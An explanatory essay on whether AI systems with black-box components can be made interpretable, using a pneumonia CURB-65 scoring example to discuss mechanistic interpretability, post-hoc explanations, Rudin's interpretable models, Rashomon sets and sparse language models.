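# Can AI systems with black-box components be made interpretable, and what can support high-stakes decisions if they cannot?

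## What is a black box, and what kinds of explanation are there?

A black box is a machine-learning model whose steps from input to output people cannot follow, either because the model is too complex or because its owner withholds access to it. Such models now inform decisions about medical treatment, credit, parole and safety. Attempts to understand them are usually called interpretability, though the word has no single agreed meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that researchers often called a model interpretable without saying which property they meant. A hospital system for patients with pneumonia helps distinguish the possible properties.

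### A hospital example

A patient arrives with pneumonia, and a clinician has to decide whether to admit them. A large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text, reads the ambulance record, the nurse's entry and the laboratory results. It reports five findings, each as a yes or a no, and a few lines of ordinary code count the yeses. The clinician weighs the total with everything else about the patient before deciding.

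In the CURB-65 score for pneumonia, NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for the health service in England, gives one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol per litre, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. NICE advises clinicians to use the score together with their own judgement. At 3 or more they should consider inpatient care; at 2 they can choose between a hospital bed and alternatives such as care at home under remote monitoring; at 0 or 1 they should consider sending the patient home. The score comes from *Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital* (2003), a study of 1,068 patients in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Within 30 days, 0.7% of patients who scored 0 had died, compared with 3.2% at a score of 1, 3% at 2, 17% at 3, 41.5% at 4 and 57% at 5.

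Anyone can check that addition, but it is harder to decide whether a patient meets each criterion. Suppose a woman of 78 has a urea of 9, a breathing rate of 24 and normal blood pressure. Age and urea give her two points. Her notes contain no formal test of her mental state, only the nurse's line "muddled since yesterday, per daughter". NICE counts a patient as confused if she scores 8 or less on a short mental test or has become disoriented in person, place or time. It is unclear whether "muddled" meets that definition. If the model counts it as confusion, her total is 3, and she moves from a group in which 3% died to one in which 17% did. Such gaps occur in real notes. *An Audit Assessing Compliance With CURB-65* found the confusion item hard to judge because staff recorded formal cognitive assessments inconsistently.

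Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested this design at a heart centre in Berlin. In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, language models extracted the items of three heart scores from the records of 255 patients, and fixed code calculated the scores. Averaged over six models, 95.0% to 99.3% of items were extracted correctly, depending on the score. Agreement with an expert panel on the resulting risk categories was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scores that the treating doctors had recorded reached 0.31, which reflects busy routine practice rather than the best that doctors can do. Other developers have the language model do the calculation too. The Brazilian tool in *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model* computes CURB-65 inside the prompt, which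 moves a readable step into the black box.

### Two sources of opacity

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box: functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that are proprietary. The two kinds need different remedies. If a company sold CURB-65 as a sealed product, the score would be a black box to every hospital that bought it, but the company could fix this by publishing one short table.

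A hospital that rents its language model through an interface faces both kinds of black box at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries and observe outputs without inspecting the model's weights, activations or intermediate computations. The hospital has slightly more access than this. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies an organisation that deploys another company's model as having grey-box access, because it holds the logs and prompts but not the internals. The model's owner has white-box access, and an outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only inputs and outputs.

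Some developers remove the access barrier altogether by letting anyone download a model's weights. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company released them in October 2026. A hospital could run such a model on its own machines and look up any number in it, but the model would still be just as complex.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. The software first turns the text into lists of numbers. Each unit then multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The output, called the unit's activation, goes on to units in the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every patient, while the activations change with each text. For example, a unit that receives 0.5 and 0.2, with weights of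 0.8 and 0.1, computes (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.42. This arithmetic is easy to check, but *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) uses the same figure to show that nobody can tell what 0.42 at neuron 456 means. It does not stand for "confused", "elderly" or any other named concept. It contributes to thousands of later sums, which are also easy to check but just as hard to interpret.

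Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as a strange position for a science. Researchers who have a network's weights can compute its output for any input, repeat every experiment exactly and change any number in the network, yet they still do not understand the system as a whole. They know its complete implementation but lack its algorithm, meaning a description of which facts about the text the network represents and what it does with them.

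A small experiment supports the distinction between having access to a model and understanding it, by showing that access to the weights can add almost nothing to a description of what a model does. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Astra write simplified formulas for networks that predicted outcomes after a stroke. The formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs when GPT-6 Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it could only query the networks. The comparison covers two networks with at most 32 units in a layer and 25 inputs, so it is weak evidence about how much someone with better tools could learn from the weights of a language model.

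### Four approaches to explanation

Each of the four main approaches answers its own question about the woman of 78.

A model is *intrinsically interpretable* if it is built so that people can follow its computation directly. The point score is interpretable in this sense because the clinician can trace the steps from the findings to the total. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use only models of this kind.

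In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers study how the trained language model got from "muddled since yesterday" to "confusion: yes". They look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable, and circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. They then alter those parts to see whether the output changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this work to decompiling, which means recovering readable code from a program that exists only in machine form.

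A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of the output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. It offers a possible reason for the "yes". One well-known method, LIME, changes the input many times, records how the output shifts, and fits a small linear formula to the results. For the patient's notes, it might assign a large weight to the word "muddled". One could also ask the language model why it answered as it did.

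The fourth approach, a *presentation-based* display, shows the clinician what she needs to check the model's answer: the nurse's sentence, a warning that no mental test is on record, and the total with and without the point for confusion. It does not try to explain how the model reached that answer. Lipton had noted that a diagnostic model could help a doctor by pointing to similar cases, without revealing how it works.

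The same screen can belong to either of the last two categories. A yellow highlight over "muddled since yesterday" may be meant to show that the model relied on those words, in which case it is a post-hoc explanation and may be false. It may instead be meant to direct the clinician to a relevant passage, which they can read and judge without knowing anything about the model. Designers do not always make clear which they intend.

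Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* uses an error by the image model CLIP to show how the mechanistic approach differs from case-by-case methods. The model would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the label identifies the source of the error but doesn't explain why the model gave the writing more weight than the fruit. Researchers who studied the model's internals found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which let them predict the error in new images.

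Lipton's own division is coarser. He distinguishes *transparency*, which concerns how a model works, from *post-hoc explanation*, which concerns what else the model can tell us. Transparency comes at three levels:

- *Simulatability* applies to the entire model. A person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation.
- *Decomposability* applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
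- *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, for instance, one can prove that training settles on a unique solution.

CURB-65 passes the first two easily. A large language model fails all three. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take more than 31,000 years, a weight of 0.42 has no evident meaning, and nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will succeed on a new problem. Lipton warns, however, against treating whole families of models as readable. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can mislead, because vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age and infancy.

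He also says that the division is not absolute, and later authors have drawn the lines differently. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies mechanistic methods as post-hoc, as do Calderon and Reichart (2024) in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*. This makes sense in terms of timing, since researchers apply these methods to a model that is already trained, but it obscures a difference in evidence. LIME uses only inputs and outputs, while a mechanistic experiment intervenes on the parts of the model that did the computing. Calderon and Reichart also use "presentation" for the form (such as scores, pictures or text) in which any explanation reaches its audience, including one that claims to describe the model's internals.

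### Faithfulness, plausibility and the people who ask

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Suppose the language model justifies its answer with the words "the daughter reports new confusion". Most clinicians would accept that explanation. But the model might have answered yes for almost any 78-year-old with pneumonia. In that case the daughter's remark made no difference, and the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A first test would be to delete the remark and run the model again.

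A fully faithful explanation must match how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. The explanation for a prediction would then be "because they are black". Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the steps inside the model.

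Roeschl and colleagues found a related gap when they let language models do the whole calculation. The models listed the items of EuroSCORE II, a surgical risk score with a complicated formula, and then stated a total. For five of the six models, the stated total exactly matched the formula's result for those items in at most 15.8% of cases. An exact match is a strict standard for such a formula, and many of the mismatches may be arithmetic errors. Still, a reader who took the listed items as the explanation of the total would usually have been wrong.

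How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on who is asking for it. Kästner and Crook define opacity relative to a person's interests and knowledge, so the same system can be clear enough for one person and opaque to another.

The developer wants to know why the model fails in order to repair it, so a faithful account of the internals would be very useful. An auditor may need less. Calderon and Reichart point out that a regulator might only have to establish that performance does not differ much between two groups of patients, which does not require knowing the cause of each decision. Access also limits what an auditor can ask for. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers can often only query the system, while internal teams may see everything. The clinician has to make a decision about this patient tonight and wants an explanation that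 applies to this case. The patient, or her daughter, needs an explanation she can dispute, which may differ from what the law entitles her to. Lipton suggests that a useful explanation for her would make claims that could be shown to be false and offer a way to change the decision if they were. "The system recorded you as confused" meets the first condition, since the patient can answer that her hearing aid was out.

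The explanations people use reflect these needs. Calderon and Reichart analysed about 2,000 papers on interpreting language models and found that researchers outside natural language processing rarely used explanations of internal components.

### The sceptical argument

Some authors doubt that anyone will ever explain a language model from the inside. Demichelis calls the hope of complete transparency vain. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) offers a proof by contradiction. If people could fully explain a language model, they would have a set of readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, an older kind of AI program that works by explicit rules. But expert systems have proved weaker than language models, so no such set can cover everything a language model does. *Understanding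 Large Language Models* (2026) describes mechanistic research as indispensable but acknowledges that existing methods give only partial explanations of relatively simple processes.

Applied to the hospital, the sceptical case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The component is opaque. Nobody can follow how the language model gets from the notes to the five findings, and neither a readable replacement nor the study of its internals will change that.
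2. A system is no more explainable than its parts. If the findings come out of a black box, so does any total that depends on them.
3. Therefore only post-hoc or presentation-based help remains. The clinician can have a reason composed after the fact, or material for checking the answer, but no account of how the system reached it.

Testing falls outside the argument, because a good record of accuracy can justify trust without explaining anything.

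The first premise combines a claim about present methods, which is easy to defend, with a claim about all future methods. The proof by contradiction tries to establish the second claim using historical evidence. Programmers never wrote rules as capable as a language model, which shows how hard such rules are to write by hand, but does not show that researchers couldn't extract them from a trained network. The proof also requires rules for every possible input, while the clinician wants to know about one word in one record.

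The hospital system already gives some reason to doubt the second premise. With the five findings on the screen, anyone can recompute the total and see that the point for confusion took the patient from 2 to 3. The only part nobody can read is why the model counted "muddled" as confusion. That would hardly matter for a patient with a total of 5, who would stay in the high-risk group without the point, but the 78-year-old woman's risk group depends on it.

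## Can the black box be replaced by a model that is readable from the start?

A hospital, bank or court does not need an explanation of a black box if a model that people can follow does the job equally well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for replacing black boxes with such models. If she were right about every task, the sceptical argument would fail at its first premise, because a readable model could replace the opaque component. The evidence supports her for tables of meaningful measurements, but it is much weaker for free text, which the hospital's language model has to read.

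### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation matched the original perfectly, it would do everything the black box does in a form that people can read, and nobody would need the black box. So as long as there is a reason to keep the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a person who receives one usually cannot tell whether their case is among that 10%.

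Rudin also describes several practical problems with black boxes, most of which she illustrates with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to weigh that separately, and some may not know they need to. The calculation also needs more than 130 factors, which staff enter by hand. If they got 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake. When a black box is paired with a second model that explains it, engineers may have to debug both if something goes wrong.

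Rudin calls it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate than black boxes, a disadvantage that might have justified using black boxes despite these drawbacks. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age or blood urea. She argues that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared. She therefore proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is.

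Rudin's conclusion depends mainly on whether accurate readable models exist for the task at hand. The argument about perfect imitation gives it less support, because it shows only that a complete explanation would make the black box redundant, and a partial explanation can be true without being complete. For example, "The model never uses the patient's postcode" might be exactly right, even though it isn't enough to base medical decisions on. Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to imitations that cover every case, not to single true statements about a model.

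### Point scores and rule lists

A point score such as CURB-65 looks like something a committee wrote, but an algorithm can also learn one from data. RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped to develop, chooses a whole number of points between −10 and 10 for each input. It looks for the set of points that makes this sum as small as possible:

average logistic loss + λ × (number of inputs with non-zero points)

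The logistic loss measures error and penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the algorithm will give up to drop an input. With 20 candidate inputs there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible scores, so the algorithm has to rule out most of them without trying them.

RiskSLIM produced a score that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for five or more, one for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts a point for release at 40 or over. A man of 22 with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, a predicted risk of 73.1%. If he were 45, he would score 0, a predicted risk of 26.9%. Each extra point multiplies the predicted odds of arrest by about 2.7. Anyone can see how much age changes the score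 and can object to it.

A readable score can still be unfair. The hand-designed Burgess parole score of 1928 gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. A reader can at least find such an item and challenge it.

In medicine, a black box can help to write a readable score. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, had a language model propose yes-or-no rules. Ordinary code then tested the rules on patient records and kept a small number, each worth one point. Their example predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis, using FEV₁, a measure of how much air a person can breathe out in one second. The score gives a point for each of the following:

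- FEV₁ has fallen by at least 15% from its best value in five years.
- FEV₁ is at or below 50% of the predicted value.
- FEV₁ is at or below 30% of the predicted value.
- The patient has needed intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home.

Two points put a patient in the high-risk group. The language model is not used once the score is finished, so a clinician who uses the score does not have to trust the model.

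A rule list works differently. The reader goes down a series of conditions and stops at the first that applies. The algorithm CORELS searches for the list with the lowest sum of two terms, the share of wrong predictions and λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list:

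1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the Broward data. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) reached a similar result with a formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions. The formula was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

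This comparison shows that courts gain little accuracy by paying for a secret tool. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it, so it is a black box because it is secret. Although the comparison is often cited as proof that simple models can replace complex ones, it does not establish whether three rules could match a large neural network on a task that suits neural networks. Both methods were also wrong about a third of the defendants.

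### Additive models and the asthma case

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the readings. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the formula is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, *b* is a constant, and each f is the curve for one input. The curves can take any shape, whereas a point score allows only steps. But the effect of one input cannot depend on another unless the designer adds a term for that pair.

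Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model of this kind, with some pair terms, to predict death among 14,199 patients with pneumonia. The curve for age is almost flat until about 50, rises gently until the mid-60s, and then climbs steeply until about 90. A reader finds the patient's age on the horizontal axis, and the height of the curve there is age's contribution to the prediction. If the curve were 0.5 higher at 78 than at 45, a 78-year-old's odds of dying would be about 1.65 times those of a 45-year-old, other things being equal.

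The term for asthma seemed backwards, because a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. Researchers had seen this pattern in the 1990s, when a team trained several models on the same patients to decide who could safely stay at home. A neural network performed best, but a separate system that learned rules from the data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors could explain the rule, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital used such a model to send these patients home, it would withdraw the treatment that kept their death rate low. The team decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

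With the additive model, the developers could see the asthma term and correct it. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for similar reasons.

Someone testing the neural network could have found the asthma problem by changing "asthma: no" to "asthma: yes" and seeing the predicted risk fall, but only if they had thought to check asthma. A reader of the additive model can look through every term without knowing in advance which one is dangerous. But the model does not show why a pattern exists. The asthma term accurately described who had died under the care hospitals gave at the time, and only people who knew the admission practice could see that it would be a bad guide to future admissions.

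The readable additive model did not lose accuracy in this case. Researchers often measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The additive model reached about 0.86, compared with about 0.85 for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

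### Why noisy data favours simple models

Rudin explains such results with the idea of the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman named the underlying effect after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many datasets allow many different models that fit about equally well, and the Rashomon set contains all of them:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the family of models considered, L(f) is the loss of model f, f* is the best model, and ε is the drop in accuracy we are willing to accept. If the best model is right 70% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is right at least 69% of the time. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read.

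Noise enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. Two patients may have identical entries in every column, yet one dies and the other recovers because of something nobody recorded. No model, however complex, can distinguish them. This limits accuracy and reduces what a model can gain from complexity. Noise also makes good models harder to tell apart. On 1,000 test cases, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 0.6 points at 99%. Many quite different models can fall within the wider margin.

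Rudin wrote in her original paper that she suspected large Rashomon sets were common. She and her collaborators have since proved that when data are noisy, simple models will perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions. She also made a stronger claim than in the paper when interviewed for *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), saying that the data behind many loan, criminal-justice and healthcare decisions are too noisy to support complex models.

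Even for tables, the argument gives a reason to expect that a readable model exists, but finding that model can be very hard. Equally accurate models in a large Rashomon set can also disagree about the same person. A defendant might be high-risk under one and low-risk under another, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either. Rudin sees having many models to choose from as an advantage, since developers can pick one that meets a fairness requirement. They can also check whether an input matters in every good model or only in the one they trained.

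The argument is much weaker when the data has little noise. For example, experts will nearly always agree on the species of a bird in a clear photograph. A complex model can then keep improving until it is almost always right, and there is no reason in the data to expect a short list of rules to do as well.

### How large is the accuracy gap?

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin's group entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. According to Rudin, interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the contest data.

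Rudin's work on the New York power grid suggests that such contests may understate the value of a readable model because they keep the data fixed. She told Scallan that she first used a black box, which recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the power company's engineers could read them and point out errors in the data, and accuracy rose well above what the black boxes had achieved. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms had differed by at most 1%. This is one researcher's account of her own project.

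Broader tests have had similar results. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, it found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In 2026, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested their one-point checklists on eight clinical prediction tasks. The checklists beat other methods for generating scores and had an AUC comparable to that of more flexible interpretable models. On two further tasks, with patients from outside the original data, the checklists separated high-risk from low-risk patients better than established guideline scores did.

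The strongest challenge comes from networks trained on huge numbers of tables before they see the one in question. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a network called TabPFN on millions of artificial tables. Without tuning, it scored an average of 0.939 on 29 real classification datasets of up to 10,000 rows, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees.

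This gap is larger than the actual difference in AUC because the scores are rescaled so that, on each dataset, the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.82 on a dataset, a rescaled gap of 0.187 would be a difference of less than 0.004. If it ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, the difference would be nearly 0.04, which could matter a great deal in a hospital. We can't tell from the average which case is typical. TabPFN's results weaken any general claim that complex models are no more accurate on tabular data, but a hospital would have to compare both kinds of model on its own patients, much as Rudin's weaker proposal requires.

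### Images and free text

Pixels and words are not meaningful variables like the columns of a table. The brightness of one pixel, for example, has no stable meaning, so a short rule about it would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define in that field. She proposes building a network that compares parts of images, as a birdwatcher might.

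Chen, Li and colleagues, working with Rudin, designed such a network. During training, it selects patches of the training photographs as prototypes, for example the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and the throat of another. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype, then uses a weighted sum of these similarities to score each species. The user sees the matching patches and how much each contributed to the score, all of which are part of the actual calculation. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from.

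This is a real gain, but only the final step is readable. An ordinary deep network still computes the similarities, and it does not show whether two heads match in colour, shape or a feature birdwatchers would not consider. Similarly, a radiologist told that a shadow "looks like" an earlier tumour would not know which features matched.

Models that read free text are harder to replace. In the hospital example, a developer could replace the language model with one readable rule: record confusion if the notes contain "confused", "disoriented" or "muddled". The rule would correctly count "muddled since yesterday, per daughter", but it would also wrongly count "no longer confused" and "muddled up her tablets", and it would miss "thinks it is 1985". The developer could add exceptions, but nurses can describe a confused patient in an unlimited number of ways, so the rule would grow long and still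 miss cases.

Rudin's argument applies once the columns exist. It supports using a readable score to combine the five findings, but the language model is used to produce those findings from the notes. People can sometimes do this in advance. The New York data included free-text repair tickets, and Rudin's team turned such material into meaningful features over many rounds of work. A hospital could likewise ask nurses to record a formal mental test, and would then need no language model for that item. Open-ended tasks, such as summarising a record or answering a patient's questions, have no fixed set of columns to fill in.

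### Language models trained to be readable

Some researchers have therefore tried to train language models that are readable themselves. The main obstacle is that one neuron (a unit in the network) often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Researchers can discourage sharing by limiting how many neurons are active at once (feature-sparse training) or how many connections exist (weight-sparse training).

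Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a mild form of feature sparsity. They changed the function that each layer applies to its activations so that strong activations suppress weak ones. For example, activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. This favours networks that give a feature its own neuron. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear interpretation for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. At first the change made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. An extra rescaling step restored the performance, but there was evidence that it also amplified weak activations in which other features could be hidden, so some of the network may have become harder to read.

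Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited each layer of a language model to the 8 most active of its 8,192 neurons at each word or word fragment. To measure readability, they gave another language model examples of text that activated a neuron and had it describe the neuron. That model then predicted, from the description alone, whether the neuron would be active on new examples. Its predictions were correct 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

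They also looked for circuits. Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. Some respond to particular words, one represents hunger, and others promote verbs about eating. When they pushed the hunger neuron strongly in the opposite direction, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. Removing all 11 neurons still left about a fifth of the original probability, so other parts of the network also contribute. For 14 of 15 further examples, they found circuits of at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

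This model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model with equal performance, which had 1,024. Across 35 small models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required about 2.3 times the width to keep performance constant. That is encouraging, but all of the models had five layers and were trained only on simple children's stories.

Weight sparsity goes further by removing connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Then, for each of 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two ways to continue a piece of code, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing the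 ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One sparse model chooses the matching mark with a circuit of 12 parts and 9 connections. An early neuron detects the opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. A later component uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that second signal determines which mark the model will write.

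A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. The model did fail in that way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a neat diagram, because the researchers used the circuit to predict an error that nobody had yet seen.

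However, the diagrams can mislead. A replication from February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that sparse models usually did have smaller circuits, which looked readable. The author then applied the same kind of pruning to a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, even though there was no reason for the model to have learned such a rule. Some parts also behaved differently in the pruned circuit than in the full model. The replication removed parts more harshly than Gao and colleagues had, and its author attributes these problems to the pruning, not the sparse training. A readable circuit therefore needs independent tests, such as the prediction about long lists, before anyone treats it as the method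 the model uses.

Compute is the larger obstacle. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The trillion-parameter model that Mistral released in October has tens of thousands of times as many weights. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao wrote that weight sparsity guarantees clean interactions between parts but comes at "a terrible cost". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes the same limit on scale.

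Researchers have applied looser constraints to much larger models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters that passes its predictions through a layer of named concepts. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models, but the network that produces those concepts is still an ordinary dense one. Many large commercial models also use a form of sparsity for efficiency, sending each word to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) presents evidence that these experts respond to fewer unrelated things than ordinary layers do. However, nearly all the weights inside each expert are non-zero, so nobody can trace its connections the way they can in a weight-sparse model.

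### Readable in form but too long to follow

A model can have readable parts and still be too long to follow, as Lipton warned of very deep decision trees. Rudin treats brevity as part of interpretability for models of tabular data because, she argues, people can handle only about seven items at once. She notes that older algorithms might use 200 conditions where 5 would be equally accurate.

How much a model's length matters depends on what someone wants to know. A decision tree with 1,000 endpoints may need only ten questions to reach any one of them. A patient could follow the ten questions that led to her result, which might be all she needs. An auditor who wants to know whether the tree ever treats asthma as protective has to search all 1,000 endpoints, though a computer can do this because the conditions have clear meanings. Even a short model can be hard to use in some settings. Ruhrberg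 Estévez and colleagues point out that a clinician can understand a term such as 0.41 × age but cannot reliably add up several such terms at the bedside without a calculator.

It is less clear whether the individual parts of sparse language models are readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

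About 15% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models passed this test reliably, and about 10% did in another, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. But most of the non-zero weights have no short description that stays accurate on new text, and a description of when a weight matters does not explain what it contributes.

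The circuits for single predictions are more like the ten questions in the decision tree, because a person can follow 11 neurons from "hungry" to "eat". Gao and colleagues read three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took roughly a day of a researcher's time. They expect that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large even if everything went well, so other AI systems might have to read them. They also accept that capable models may perform some tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

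## Can a system be understood when one of its components cannot?

If nobody can replace the hospital's language model with something readable, the sceptical argument rests on its second premise, that a system is no more explainable than its parts. This is true of a complete explanation, because a full account of how the system reached a total of 3 would have to include how the language model read the notes. But people can answer many narrower questions about a system while one part stays opaque. The premise also leaves out the opposite problem, that some systems fail in ways nobody could have worked out by studying each part separately.

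### What the point score explains

Suppose the language model reads each of the five findings correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The probability that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. More than one patient in five would therefore have at least one finding misread, even though the code always adds correctly.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a badly written record makes several findings hard to read. If each finding is still correct for 95% of patients, the share of patients with all five correct could range from 75%, if no patient had more than one error, to 95%, if the errors all fell on the same patients.

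The point score shows exactly how each patient's total was calculated from the findings, but not why a finding is wrong. If the model records "confusion: yes" for a patient whose notes read "no longer confused", the total will be wrong even though the points were added correctly.

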